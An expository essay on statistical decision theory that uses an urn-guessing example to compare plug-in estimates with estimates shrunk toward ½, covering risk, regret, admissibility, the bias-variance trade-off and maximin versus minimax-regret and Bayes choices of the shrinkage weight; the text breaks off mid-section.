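# Shrunken estimates versus plug-in estimates in decisions made from a sample

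## The guessing problem and how a decision rule is scored

In statistics, a decision rule is a procedure, fixed before the data come in, for turning data into an action. The most common kind, called a plug-in rule, takes an estimate from the sample and acts as if it were the true value. A shrunken rule first pulls the estimate part of the way toward a neutral midpoint, then acts on the result. The pull adds a systematic error, because the midpoint does not depend on the data, but it also reduces the random error from sampling. Which effect is larger depends on the true value, which the decision-maker does not know.

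Plug-in estimates are common in economics. According to Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, researchers studying the choice of an interest-rate path usually work out the best policy for every possible value of a model's parameters, then substitute their estimates for the unknown values. This substitution can lead to worse decisions even when there is only one unknown, as Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) illustrate with an urn in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*.

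### The urn

The urn holds black and white balls. The share of black balls, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1, and the player does not know it. The player draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back, and repeats this until there have been n draws, of which r are black. The player then names a guess of θ and receives a payoff of

1 − (guess − θ)².

A perfect guess scores 1. Any other guess scores 1 minus its squared error, which is called the loss. Missing by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 and missing by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

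The same urn can yield many different samples. The sampling distribution gives the probability of each count of black balls for a given true share:

Pr(r black) = C(n, r) θʳ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ,

where C(n, r) is the number of orders in which r black and n − r white balls can appear. Take four draws from an urn whose true share is 0.4. One particular order, say black, white, white, white, has probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0864. The single black ball could have come in any of four places, so the probability of exactly one black ball is 4 × 0.0864, or about 0.35. The probability of no black balls at all is 0.6⁴, about 0.13. Note that four draws can only produce sample shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. None of these equals 0.4, so a player who reports the sample share is certain to be wrong, and about one time in eight will declare that the urn contains no black balls.

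Blesch and Eisenhauer's example uses 50 draws, so there are 51 possible counts. With θ = 0.4, the most probable count is 20, which matches the true share but comes up only about 11 per cent of the time. Roughly nine samples in ten have counts from 15 to 25, or sample shares from 0.3 to 0.5.

The sampling distribution is centred at the true share, which is 0.4 here but varies between urns. The range of possible true shares has its midpoint at ½ for every urn, and shrinking moves a guess toward this midpoint. The player cannot shrink a guess toward the centre of the sampling distribution without knowing where that centre is.

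### Two ways to guess

The plug-in guess is the sample share, r/n. The shrunken guess is a weighted average of the sample share and the midpoint:

λ(r/n) + (1 − λ)/2.

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the guess relies on the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the plug-in rule, while λ = 0 gives a guess of ½ no matter what the player has drawn. Blesch and Eisenhauer compare λ = 1 with λ = 0.9.

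| Black balls in 50 draws | Plug-in guess | Shrunken guess, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The adjustment is always a tenth of the distance from the sample share to ½, so it is larger for more lopsided samples and zero for an evenly split one.

There is another way to arrive at the same guesses. Suppose the player adds m imaginary draws to the real ones, half of them black, and then reports the share of black balls in the enlarged sample. That share is

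(r + m/2) / (n + m) = [n/(n + m)] × (r/n) + [m/(n + m)] × ½,

which is the shrunken rule with λ = n/(n + m). Solving for m gives m = n(1 − λ)/λ. For n = 50 and λ = 0.9 this comes to about 5.6 imaginary draws, 2.8 of them black. With 5 real black balls the player would report 7.8/55.6, or 0.14, as in the table. The fractions do no harm, since nobody has to draw these balls. The device itself is old. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, adds one black and one white ball, so that four draws without a black ball give a guess of 1/6 where the plug-in guess is 0.

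Imaginary draws make λ easier to judge. With 50 real draws, choosing λ = 0.9 is equivalent to adding about 5.6 imaginary ones, half of them black. The obvious objection is that the added draws are invented, and nothing about the urn implies that half of them should be black. Any defence of shrinking has to rest on how well the resulting guesses do.

### Scoring a rule before the draw

Even after seeing the sample, the player cannot tell which of two guesses is closer to θ without knowing θ. The mathematician Abraham Wald avoided this problem by comparing procedures before the data arrive. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) gives the example of a lot of manufactured goods that contains an unknown proportion of defective units. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so someone must accept or reject the lot based on a sample. This is similar to the urn problem, except that the inspector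 chooses between two actions instead of making a guess and does not put the units back.

Wald scored a rule by calculating its expected loss, which he called risk, at every possible value of θ. For a given θ, each possible sample leads to an action under the rule, and that action leads to a loss. The risk is the sum of these losses, each weighted by the probability of its sample at that θ. In the urn, the expected payoff is 1 minus the risk. The rule's score is the whole curve of risk across all values of θ.

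Here is the calculation for four draws and a true share of 0.4.

| Black balls | Probability | Plug-in guess | Loss | Shrunken guess, λ = 0.9 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1296 | 0.00 | 0.1600 | 0.050 | 0.1225 |
| 1 | 0.3456 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.275 | 0.0156 |
| 2 | 0.3456 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.500 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.1536 | 0.75 | 0.1225 | 0.725 | 0.1056 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 1.00 | 0.3600 | 0.950 | 0.3025 |

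Weighting each possible loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of 0.0600 for the plug-in rule and 0.0487 for the shrunken rule. More than two fifths of the difference comes from the case in which no black ball is drawn. At other true shares of black balls, the plug-in rule can have the lower expected loss.

People have long found the "pick a value of θ" step confusing. The calculation is hypothetical. Brown (2000), in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory*, stresses that it does not assume that θ is fixed at that value or that the player will face a long run of identical urns. Repeating the calculation for every value of θ lets one draw conclusions that hold whatever the true value is.

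One limitation does remain. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of how economists turn evidence into advice, points out that guarantees of this kind apply to the procedure that produces a recommendation, not to the particular recommendation that one sample produces. A player who has drawn 20 black balls from the 0.4 urn would have done better with the plug-in rule, which is exactly right for that sample, even though the shrunken rule has the lower expected loss at 0.4.

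With fifty draws and θ = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.0048 for the plug-in rule and 0.0040 for the shrunken one. The expected payoffs, 0.9952 and 0.9960, look close partly because of the 1 in the payoff formula, which is arbitrary. If Blesch and Eisenhauer had used 100 instead, the payoffs would look even closer, though no guess would have changed. Comparing the losses proportionally is more useful, and shrinking reduces the expected loss by about 17 per cent at this true share. The absolute reduction can only be small, because the plug-in rule's expected loss with fifty draws never exceeds 0.005. Whether a 17 per cent reduction matters depends on how serious a unit of squared error is for the person deciding.

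### Regret, domination and admissibility

A rule's regret is the best payoff attainable by someone who knows the truth, minus the rule's expected payoff. In the urn problem, someone who knows the truth always earns 1, so regret equals expected loss. The two differ when the best attainable payoff is higher under some truths than others.

Manski (2019) gives a medical example in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*. Patients on the standard treatment for a cancer live one year on average. A new treatment gives them either a third of a year or five years, and doctors choose between the treatments by a conventional significance test on trial data. The test leads them to adopt a bad new treatment with probability 0.05 and to pass up a good one with probability 0.20. If the new treatment is bad, regret is 0.05 × 2/3 of a year, or about twelve days. If it is good, regret is 0.20 × 4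 years, or nearly ten months. Regret is therefore larger when the new treatment is good, even though the expected payoff is also far higher, at 4.2 years of life compared with just under one year when the treatment is bad.

One rule dominates another if it does at least as well at every true value and better at some. For example, suppose a player sees fifty draws but reports the share of black balls among only the first forty. The plug-in guess from all fifty dominates this rule because its expected loss is lower at every θ strictly between 0 and 1 and the same at 0 and 1. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

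Admissibility is a weak requirement, since even a rule that ignores the sample and always guesses ½ meets it. That rule has zero loss when θ is ½, and a rule can match that only by guessing ½ after every possible sample, so no other rule can dominate it. The same argument applies to always guessing 0.3. It also explains why, as Kitagawa and Martinalli note, a rule with the lowest expected loss at every parameter value rarely exists. In the urn problem, such a rule would have to guess both ½ and 0.3 after every sample, which is impossible. Choosing λ therefore takes a criterion beyond admissibility, such as expected loss in the worst case or averaged over true shares. Comparing two rules also doesn't settle whether either is admissible, because even if neither dominates the other, a third might dominate both.

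### As-if optimization

The economist Charles Manski calls the plug-in approach as-if optimization. In *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2021), he describes a researcher who specifies a model, computes a point estimate of its parameters, and chooses the action that would be best if the estimate were accurate. In the urn problem, a player who knows θ does best to guess θ, so a player who treats r/n as θ guesses r/n.

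Under squared error, a shrunken guess is also an estimate, and the player who announces it is acting as if that estimate were true. The label "as-if optimization" then means little. The rules differ in how they treat the sample share, and Manski uses this difference to classify them. He says that a rule by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, which pulls the sample average toward ½, is not as-if optimization because it allows for the imprecision of the average.

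As-if optimization is appealing partly because it is convenient. Finding the best action for one estimate is far easier than comparing procedures over every possible sample and every possible truth. It also fits the usual division of labour, in which researchers publish estimates and officials who never see the data act on them. When researchers justify it statistically, they nearly always rely on large samples. They show that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth as the number of observations grows without limit, and they can often also show how fast it converges and what distribution its errors approach.

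Manski grants that such results are suggestive but denies that they show the rule performs well. In the urn example, a rule that gives ½ for any sample of up to a million draws and r/n for anything larger is also consistent, because consistency depends only on what happens as the sample grows without limit. A player with fifty draws who uses this rule ignores the sample. Since both this rule and the plug-in rule are consistent, consistency is not a sufficient reason to use either with fifty draws. The difference between consistency and performance in a finite sample matters more in models with many unknowns, and Kitagawa and Martinalli observe that macroeconomic samples tend to be small relative to the number of parameters researchers estimate from them.

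Manski's criticism is of the argument for the plug-in rule and doesn't show that the rule performs badly. He reports cases where it does well in finite samples. In trials that assign patients evenly to two treatments, choosing the treatment with the better average result minimizes the largest possible regret, exactly or nearly so. Doubts about the two-step procedure are older than this literature. Trygve Haavelmo, who gave econometrics its basis in probability in 1944, suspected that estimating first and deciding afterwards might be inefficient and recommended Wald's approach. But he warned that it involved heavy algebra, and he sketched a plug-in example to keep the problem tractable.

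### What "robust" means here

Blesch and Eisenhauer call the rule with λ = 0.9 robust because its performance varies less across the possible true shares than the plug-in rule's does. In statistics, "robust" can also describe an estimate that a few extreme observations barely change, or a finding that still holds under different assumptions. In the control-theory tradition behind *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), it describes decision rules that still perform well when the model is somewhat wrong.

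In the urn problem, the draws are independent and the binomial formula is exact, so only the value of θ is unknown. A robust rule here is one chosen to perform acceptably over many possible values of θ. If the balls were badly mixed, so that one black draw made another more likely, the formula would be wrong, and λ = 0.9 was not chosen to guard against that.

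## Where shrinking helps and where it hurts

Because shrinking always pulls the guess toward ½, it moves the guess toward the truth in some samples and away from it in others.

### One urn, count by count

With a true share of 0.4 in the urn, fifty draws and λ = 0.9, shrinking helps if 19 draws are black, because it moves the guess from 0.38 to 0.392. If 20 are black, the plug-in guess is exactly right and the shrunken guess is 0.41. Shrinking hurts from 20 to 24 black draws because the sample share is already at or above the true share, and shrinking pulls it up toward ½. The two rules agree at 25. From 26 upward, the sample share is above ½, so shrinking pulls it down, closer to the true share.

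| Black balls | Probability | Closer guess | Contribution to the gain from shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | 0.4465 | Shrunken | +0.00090 |
| 20 to 24 | 0.4557 | Plug-in | −0.00016 |
| 25 | 0.0405 | Tie | 0 |
| 26 to 50 | 0.0573 | Shrunken | +0.00007 |

The last column is the plug-in rule's loss minus the shrunken rule's, weighted by the probability of each count. It sums to 0.0008, the difference between the expected losses of 0.0048 and 0.0040.

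The shrunken guess is closer about half the time and the plug-in guess 46 per cent of the time, so most of the advantage of shrinking must come from winning by larger margins. The plug-in rule's biggest win comes at 22 black balls, where it guesses 0.44 and the shrunken rule guesses 0.446, a difference in loss of about 0.0005. With 12 black balls the guesses are 0.24 and 0.266, and shrinking reduces the loss by about 0.0076, roughly fifteen times as much. Shrinking adjusts the guess more when the sample is lopsided, and under squared error the same adjustment changes the loss more when the guess is far off.

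Blesch and Eisenhauer attribute the shrunken rule's advantage to samples whose share is below the true share. They don't mention the counts of 26 and above, where the rule also does better. The omission is minor for this urn, because those counts account for only 7 or 8 per cent of the gross gain. If the true share were ½, the two tails would contribute equally.

They also write that the plug-in rule does better at the centre of the distribution and, a paragraph later, that the shrunken rule does better in the centre of the parameter space. These statements are compatible because the first is about the likeliest samples from a single urn (those with counts near 20 when θ is 0.4), while the second is about which urns favour shrinking (those with θ near ½).

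In this urn, the plug-in rule can guess exactly 0.4, the correct value, but no count leads the shrunken rule to that guess. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, compares an unadjusted estimate to a stopped clock, which twice a day is more accurate than a clock that runs five minutes slow, though few people would choose the stopped clock for that reason.

Other urns give quite different results. If θ is ½, shrinking always moves the guess toward the truth and removes a tenth of the error, so the loss falls by 19 per cent at every count except 25, where both guesses are exactly right. If θ is 0.1, the shrunken guess is closer when 3 or fewer balls are black, which happens a quarter of the time, and is almost never closer otherwise. The most likely count is 5, for which the plug-in guess is exactly right and the shrunken guess is 0.14.

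### Variance and bias

A short calculation replaces the count-by-count comparison with a formula for any θ. The error of the shrunken guess splits into two parts:

guess − θ = λ(r/n − θ) + (1 − λ)(½ − θ).

The part with r/n varies from sample to sample and averages zero, because the sample share equals θ on average. The other part is the same in every sample. When the sum is squared, the cross term is a fixed number times something that averages zero, so it also averages zero. This leaves the two squared parts, and the expected loss is λ² times the variance of the sample share, plus (1 − λ)²(θ − ½)².

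To find the variance, count each draw as 1 if black and 0 if white. A black draw misses θ by 1 − θ and has probability θ. A white one misses by θ and has probability 1 − θ. The average squared miss is θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ², which simplifies to θ(1 − θ). Averaging n independent draws divides this by n, so

expected loss = λ²θ(1 − θ)/n + (1 − λ)²(θ − ½)².

Statisticians call these terms the variance and the squared bias of the guess. Setting λ = 1 removes the bias and leaves only the variance, θ(1 − θ)/n, which is the plug-in rule's expected loss.

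Rasmusen gives a simple case in which it is sensible to accept some bias. Someone wants to estimate the mean of a quantity and has one observation of it, with a variance of 20, and one equally noisy observation of another quantity whose mean is 2 higher. If the errors are independent, averaging the two observations cuts the variance to 10 and introduces a bias of 1, so the expected squared error is 11 instead of 20. With a billion observations of each quantity, the variance would be negligible either way, but averaging would still add a bias of 1, so it would be the worse choice.

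In the urn, setting λ = 0.9 cuts the variance by 19 per cent and adds a squared bias equal to 1 per cent of the squared distance between θ and ½. Here are the results for fifty draws. Each row also holds for 1 − θ, since swapping the colours does not affect the results.

| True share | Plug-in: expected loss | Shrunken: variance | Shrunken: squared bias | Shrunken: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
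| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00250 | 0.00250 |
| 0.1 | 0.00180 | 0.00146 | 0.00160 | 0.00306 |
| 0.2 | 0.00320 | 0.00259 | 0.00090 | 0.00349 |
| 0.3 | 0.00420 | 0.00340 | 0.00040 | 0.00380 |
| 0.4 | 0.00480 | 0.00389 | 0.00010 | 0.00399 |
| 0.5 | 0.00500 | 0.00405 | 0 | 0.00405 |

At θ = 0.1 the shrunken rule's expected loss is 70 per cent higher than the plug-in rule's, and at θ = ½ it is 19 per cent lower. The absolute differences are closer, about 0.0013 higher and 0.00095 lower. The percentages differ more because the plug-in rule's expected loss is so small in urns that are nearly all one colour. If every ball is white, every sample is all white, so the plug-in guess is always right and the shrunken guess is always off by 0.05.

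### The break-even interval

The shrunken rule has the lower expected loss when the squared bias it adds is smaller than the variance it removes:

(1 − λ)²(θ − ½)² < (1 − λ²)θ(1 − θ)/n.

Since 1 − λ² is (1 − λ)(1 + λ), one factor of 1 − λ cancels from both sides. Replacing θ(1 − θ) with the equivalent ¼ − (θ − ½)² and collecting terms gives

(θ − ½)² < (1 + λ) / (4[n(1 − λ) + 1 + λ]).

For n = 50 and λ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.9/27.6, or about 0.0688, and its square root is 0.262, so the break-even interval runs from 0.238 to 0.762. For a fixed λ, the interval narrows as the number of draws grows.

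It also depends on how hard the player shrinks. These are the intervals for fifty draws:

| Weight λ | Break-even interval | Cut in expected loss at θ = ½ | Expected loss added at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.053 to 0.947 | 2% | 0.000025 |
| 0.9 | 0.238 to 0.762 | 19% | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.305 to 0.695 | 36% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.381 to 0.619 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.430 to 0.570 | 100% | 0.25 |

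Shrinking harder gives a larger gain over a smaller range of urns, and the potential harm grows quickly. With λ = 0.5, shrinking adds more than twelve times as much expected loss at θ = 0 as the plug-in rule has in its worst urn.

The bottom row shows the rule that ignores the sample and always guesses ½. It beats the sample share whenever the distance between θ and ½ is less than the standard deviation of the sample share, which is about 0.07 for these urns. Rasmusen makes the same comparison with a rule that always guesses 17. That rule beats a single observation whenever the distance between 17 and the truth is less than the standard deviation of the observation.

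The same trade-off appears when the data follow a normal distribution. In the lecture notes *Bayes estimators*, Hoff (2013) takes n observations with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and multiplies their average by a number a between 0 and 1. The shrunken average has lower expected loss than the unshrunken average when θ is within √[(1 + a)/(n(1 − a))] of zero. This limit grows without bound as a approaches 1 and falls toward 1/√n as a approaches 0. Hoff advises considering shrinkage if you are confident that θ lies inside the limit.

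The player has to get that confidence from something other than the formula, because the break-even interval is a range of true shares and the player sees only a sample share. Drawing 15 black balls out of 50 gives a sample share of 0.3, which is inside the interval for λ = 0.9, but the urn's true share could easily be 0.2, which is outside it. A player who shrinks only when the sample share is inside the interval is using a third rule, and would have to work out its expected loss separately.

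### Why the gain peaks at ½

The gain from shrinking is the plug-in rule's expected loss minus the shrunken rule's. For fifty draws and λ = 0.9 it is

0.0038 θ(1 − θ) − 0.01(θ − ½)².

Variance and bias both favour shrinking most when the true share θ is ½. Shrinking removes the most variance there, because an evenly mixed urn gives the most variable samples, while an urn with only one colour gives the same sample every time and leaves no sampling noise to reduce. Shrinking also adds no bias at θ = ½, because the rule pulls its guesses towards that value.

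If we again write θ(1 − θ) as ¼ − (θ − ½)², the gain becomes 0.00095 − 0.0138(θ − ½)². The growing bias accounts for 0.01 of the 0.0138 and the shrinking noise for the other 0.0038, so bias causes about 72 per cent of the decline in the gain as θ moves away from ½.

Moving the target separates the two effects. Suppose the player pulls the sample share a tenth of the way toward ¼ instead of ½. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, gives the expected loss for any target, and the only change is that the squared bias now depends on the distance from θ to that target. The gain becomes

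0.0038 θ(1 − θ) − 0.01(θ − ¼)².

The noise term is still most favourable at ½, but the bias term is most favourable at ¼. Setting the gain's slope to zero gives 0.0038(1 − 2θ) = 0.02(θ − ¼), so the gain peaks at θ ≈ 0.32, a weighted average of ½ and ¼ with 28 per cent of the weight on ½. The gain is 0.00078 at the peak, compared with 0.00071 at the target and 0.00033 at ½. The break-even interval now runs from 0.08 to 0.56. For an urn that is 90 per cent black, shrinking now has an expected loss of 0.0057, more than three times the plug-in rule's 0.0018.

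Measuring the gain as a percentage of the plug-in rule's expected loss moves the peak back to the target, because dividing by that loss removes the effect of noise that varies with θ. Shrinking toward ¼ cuts the expected loss by 19 per cent at θ = ¼ and by about 18 per cent at θ = 0.32. In Hoff's normal example the noise is the same at every θ, so the gain peaks exactly at the target by either measure.

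The target need not be ½, or even a sensible number. Rasmusen argues that shrinking helps by making the estimate depend less on the data, and that any fixed target can do this. The target determines which true values benefit. Hoff plots three rules for ten draws, each putting 80 per cent of the weight on its target, which is ¼, ½ or ¾. Each rule does very well when θ is near its target and badly when θ is far from it. When θ is ½, for example, the rule that shrinks toward ¼ has an expected loss of 0.041, against 0.025 for the plug-in rule and 0.001 for the rule that shrinks toward ½.

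The case for ½ in the urn problem is that it treats the colours alike. A player who has no reason to expect more black balls than white has no reason to move the guess above or below ½. But this symmetry does not make urns with nearly equal numbers of black and white balls any more likely.

### The ideal weight for a known urn

Suppose someone who knew θ had to choose λ for the player. A smaller λ reduces the variance and increases the bias, and the best choice is where a small change in λ alters the two by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the slope of the expected loss with respect to λ to zero gives

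λθ(1 − θ)/n = (1 − λ)(θ − ½)²,

and solving for λ gives the ideal weight:

(θ − ½)² / [(θ − ½)² + θ(1 − θ)/n].

Rasmusen derives the equivalent for a single observation and calls the resulting rule the oracle estimator because using it requires knowing the truth. The ideal weights for fifty draws from the urn are as follows.

| True share | Ideal weight | Expected loss at the ideal weight | Plug-in: expected loss |
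|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.00178 | 0.00180 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.00309 | 0.00320 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.00380 | 0.00420 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.00324 | 0.00480 |
| 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.00166 | 0.00495 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00500 |

The expected loss at the ideal weight is the plug-in rule's expected loss multiplied by that weight. At θ = 0.4, ideal shrinking would cut the expected loss by 32 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for λ = 0.9. The possible gains are heavily concentrated near the target, and at θ = 0.1 even the ideal weight cuts the loss by only about 1 per cent.

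The formula also shows how far a player can miss the ideal weight and still do better than the plug-in rule. For a given θ, expected loss is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at the ideal weight. The parabola is symmetric and the plug-in rule is λ = 1, so a player can shrink up to twice as much as the ideal before doing worse than the plug-in rule. At θ = 0.4, any weight between 0.35 and 1 does better. At θ = 0.1, the weight has to be between 0.978 and 1, and a player who uses 0.9 shrinks about nine times as much as the ideal.

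Some shrinking therefore helps at every θ strictly between 0 and 1. At θ = ½, it is best to shrink all the way and ignore the sample. A little shrinking helps even far from ½ because the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1 − λ, while the squared bias grows with the square of 1 − λ. A small enough adjustment therefore reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

But no fixed λ below 1 helps for every θ. As θ approaches 0 or 1, the sampling noise disappears, while the squared bias approaches (1 − λ)²/4, which is positive. Even λ = 0.999 does worse than the plug-in rule when θ is below about 0.006. The claim that a little shrinking always helps is true only if the amount can depend on the unknown θ.

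Estimating the ideal weight from the sample can produce very large errors. Rasmusen gives an example with a single normal observation y that has mean μ and variance σ². The ideal multiplier for shrinking toward zero is μ²/(μ² + σ²), or 1 − σ²/(μ² + σ²). Since y² averages μ² + σ², one might put y² in its place, which gives the guess y − σ²/y. This guess is enormous when y is close to zero, and its expected squared error is infinite. An estimated weight in the urn problem would not have this effect, because the guess would stay between the sample share and ½. But the formula for a fixed λ would not give the expected loss, because errors in the weight would depend on the same draws as errors in the sample share.

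### Why no other rule dominates either one

Blesch and Eisenhauer observe that the plug-in rule does better at θ = 0.1 and the shrunken rule at θ = 0.4, and conclude that both are admissible. The conclusion is correct, but it does not follow from comparing only two rules.

A rule can be inadmissible even if the shrunken rule does not dominate it, because some other rule may. For example, suppose a rule reports the share among only the first forty of the fifty draws. At θ = 0.1 its expected loss is 0.00225, lower than the shrunken rule's 0.00306, but at θ = ½ its expected loss is 0.00625, higher than the shrunken rule's 0.00405. Neither of these rules dominates the other, but the forty-draw rule is inadmissible because reporting the share among all fifty draws dominates it.

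To prove that no rule dominates a given one, we have to rule out every possible rival at once. The standard approach uses Bayes rules, which have the lowest expected loss when averaged over the possible true shares with stated prior weights. Mackey, Kumar and Zhang (2015) give a short argument in *STATS 300A*, lecture notes from Stanford. Suppose a rule is the only Bayes rule for some prior, and a rival's expected loss is at least as low at every true share θ. The rival's average expected loss under that prior is then at least as low too, so the rival is also a Bayes rule for that prior. Since there is only one, the rival must be the original rule, which means no other rule can dominate it.

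It remains to find a prior for which the shrunken rule is the only Bayes rule. After r black balls in n draws, the best guess g minimizes the squared error (g − θ)² averaged over θ, where each θ counts in proportion to its prior weight times θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Under squared error, the best guess is the weighted mean of θ. If the prior weights are proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵃ⁻¹, which statisticians call a symmetric beta distribution, this mean is

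(r + a)/(n + 2a).

This is the guess you get by adding 2a imaginary draws to the sample. With fifty real draws and λ = 0.9, a is about 2.8. The shrunken rule is the Bayes rule for the prior that those imaginary draws represent. The proof uses this prior only to rule out rival rules, so the player does not have to believe it.

The Bayes rule must also be unique. It is here, because under squared error there is only one best guess after each count, and this prior gives every count from 0 to 50 a positive probability. Hoff shows that uniqueness can fail with a prior that puts half its weight on an all-white urn and half on an all-black one. Only all-white or all-black samples can then occur, so any rule that guesses 0 after an all-white sample and 1 after an all-black one has zero average error, whatever it guesses after a mixed sample. One such rule absurdly gives the share of white balls as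 its guess when the sample is mixed. It is a Bayes rule for that prior, even though the plug-in rule dominates it.

The plug-in rule is harder to prove admissible. The formula above gives r/n only when a = 0, and the weights θ⁻¹(1 − θ)⁻¹ then have an infinite total, so they do not form a probability distribution. A different prior would not help. Hoff proves that under squared error a Bayes rule can be right on average at every θ only if its average expected loss is zero. The sample share is right on average at every θ, so its prior would have to be confined to urns of a single colour, and such priors do not give a unique Bayes rule. The same difficulty arises with normal data. In *STATS 300A*, another lecture from the Stanford course, Mackey, Venugopal and colleagues (2015) prove that any weighted average of the sample mean and a constant is admissible because it is a unique Bayes rule,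 provided the constant gets some weight. For the sample mean itself they need a longer argument with a sequence of ever flatter priors.

In the urn problem, a shorter way is to change the loss function temporarily. Dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ) multiplies every rule's expected loss by the same positive number at any given θ between 0 and 1, so it cannot change which of two rules does better there. If the plug-in rule is the only Bayes rule under the new loss, no rule can dominate it under the old one. This argument does not depend on whether the new loss is a better standard for judging guesses.

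If every θ has equal prior weight, dividing by θ(1 − θ) lowers both exponents by one, so after r black balls the weights are proportional to θʳ⁻¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ⁻¹. For any mixed sample, their mean is the plug-in guess, r/n. If there are no black balls, the weights grow so fast near θ = 0 that any guess other than 0 has an infinite average loss, so the best guess is 0. For the same reason, it is 1 when every ball is black. The plug-in rule therefore gives the only best guess after every count. *Solutions to the Exercises of Section 2.11* shows that the rule's expected loss under the new function is 1/n at every θ, so its average loss is finite, as the proof requires.

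The argument holds even though the division is impossible when the true share θ is 0 or 1. A rival that dominates the plug-in rule over the whole range must do at least as well at every θ strictly between 0 and 1, and the argument shows that only the plug-in rule itself does. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1993), in *Corrections to "Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes"*, use a similar method for a different estimator. They let θ approach the end of its range to determine the guesses for the extreme samples, then divide by θ(1 − θ) to determine the rest.

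These arguments cover every λ above 0 and up to 1, and always guessing ½ is also admissible. The plug-in rule dominates any rule with a weight above 1, because such a weight pushes the guess away from ½, which increases the variance and adds bias.

*Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* (Skibinsky and Rukhin, 1989) describes a theorem, proved by Johnson in 1971, that gives the exact set of admissible rules for this problem. An admissible rule's estimates may be 0 for all counts up to some point and 1 for all counts from some higher point on, but between those points they must follow a Bayes formula. The shrunken rule follows such a formula at every count, and the plug-in rule follows one at every count except 0 and n.

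Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One such rule, for three draws, is to guess ¼, ⅓, ⅔ and ¾ after zero, one, two and three black balls. These guesses rise with the number of black balls, treat the colours alike and avoid the extremes, but Skibinsky and Rukhin show that the rule is inadmissible. Guessing 0.23, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.77 instead gives a lower expected loss at every true share.

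## How far to shrink: worst case, regret and averages

No fixed weight λ gives the lowest expected loss in every urn, so the player has to reduce each rule's expected losses across urns to a single number before ranking the rules. Blesch and Eisenhauer do this in three ways. The maximin criterion scores a rule by its expected payoff in its worst urn. Minimax regret uses the rule's largest regret in any urn. The Bayes criterion uses the rule's average payoff over all urns, with prior weights that the player has to supply. For fifty draws, maximin and minimax regret both give λ = 0.876, and the Bayes criterion with equal weight on every true share gives λ = 0.962.

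### The best worst case

Write d for θ − ½. Since θ(1 − θ) equals ¼ − d², the expected loss of a shrunken rule is

λ²/(4n) + [(1 − λ)² − λ²/n] d².

The first term is the expected loss in an evenly mixed urn, and the bracket controls how the loss changes as the urn gets more lopsided. When λ is close to 1 the bracket is negative, so the evenly mixed urn is the worst one. When λ is small the bracket is positive, and the worst urns are those with balls of only one colour, where the loss is (1 − λ)²/4. Lowering λ from 1 improves the worst case until these two losses meet, and after that it makes the worst case worse. They meet when the bracket is zero:

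(1 − λ)² = λ²/n, which gives λ = √n/(1 + √n).

For fifty draws this is 0.876, and the expected loss is 1/[4(1 + √n)²], or 0.00384, for every urn. The rule is equivalent to adding √n imaginary draws, here about 7.07, half of them black. An all-white urn provides a check. Samples from it never contain a black ball, so the guess is always 3.54/57.07, or 0.062, and the loss is the square of that, 0.00384.

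The plug-in rule's worst-case expected loss is 30 per cent higher than the maximin rule's, while the worst case for λ = 0.9 is only about 5 per cent higher. But the maximin rule does worse than the plug-in rule for lopsided urns. At θ = 0.1 its expected loss is more than twice the plug-in rule's 0.0018, and its loss is lower only when θ is between 0.26 and 0.74.

### Regret and the next ball

Regret equals expected loss in the guessing problem, so minimax regret leads to the same weight.

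A small change to the problem makes the two criteria differ. Suppose the player has to predict the next ball, which counts as 1 if black and 0 if white. The player can choose any number from 0 to 1 and loses the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. As Manski explains, the expected loss is now the variance of the outcome plus the expected squared error of the prediction as an estimate of θ. Even someone who knew θ could not avoid the variance, θ(1 − θ). Regret leaves it out, so the minimax-regret prediction is still the weighted average with λ = √n/(1 + √n).

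Maximin keeps the variance in the loss, which leads to a very different rule. A player who always predicts ½ loses 0.25 whichever colour comes up. Any other rule has an expected loss above 0.25 in the evenly mixed urn, because its squared error is added to a variance of 0.25. The maximin player therefore ignores the sample, however large it is. With fifty draws from an urn that is 10 per cent black, this player has an expected loss of 0.25, while the minimax-regret player has one of 0.094. The maximin player's worst case is only slightly better, at 0.25 instead of 0.254.

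The statistician Leonard Savage had this kind of behaviour in mind in 1951 when he called maximin "ultrapessimistic". Manski quotes him and adds that doctors who used maximin to choose between treatments would commonly ignore trial data, which is one of Manski's reasons for judging rules by maximum regret. The complaint does not apply to estimating θ itself, where all of the loss comes from not knowing θ and the maximin rule gives the sample 88 per cent of the weight.

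### Averaging over urns

If every θ from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, the average of θ(1 − θ) is 1/6 and the average of (θ − ½)² is 1/12. The average loss of a shrunken rule is then

λ²/(6n) + (1 − λ)²/12.

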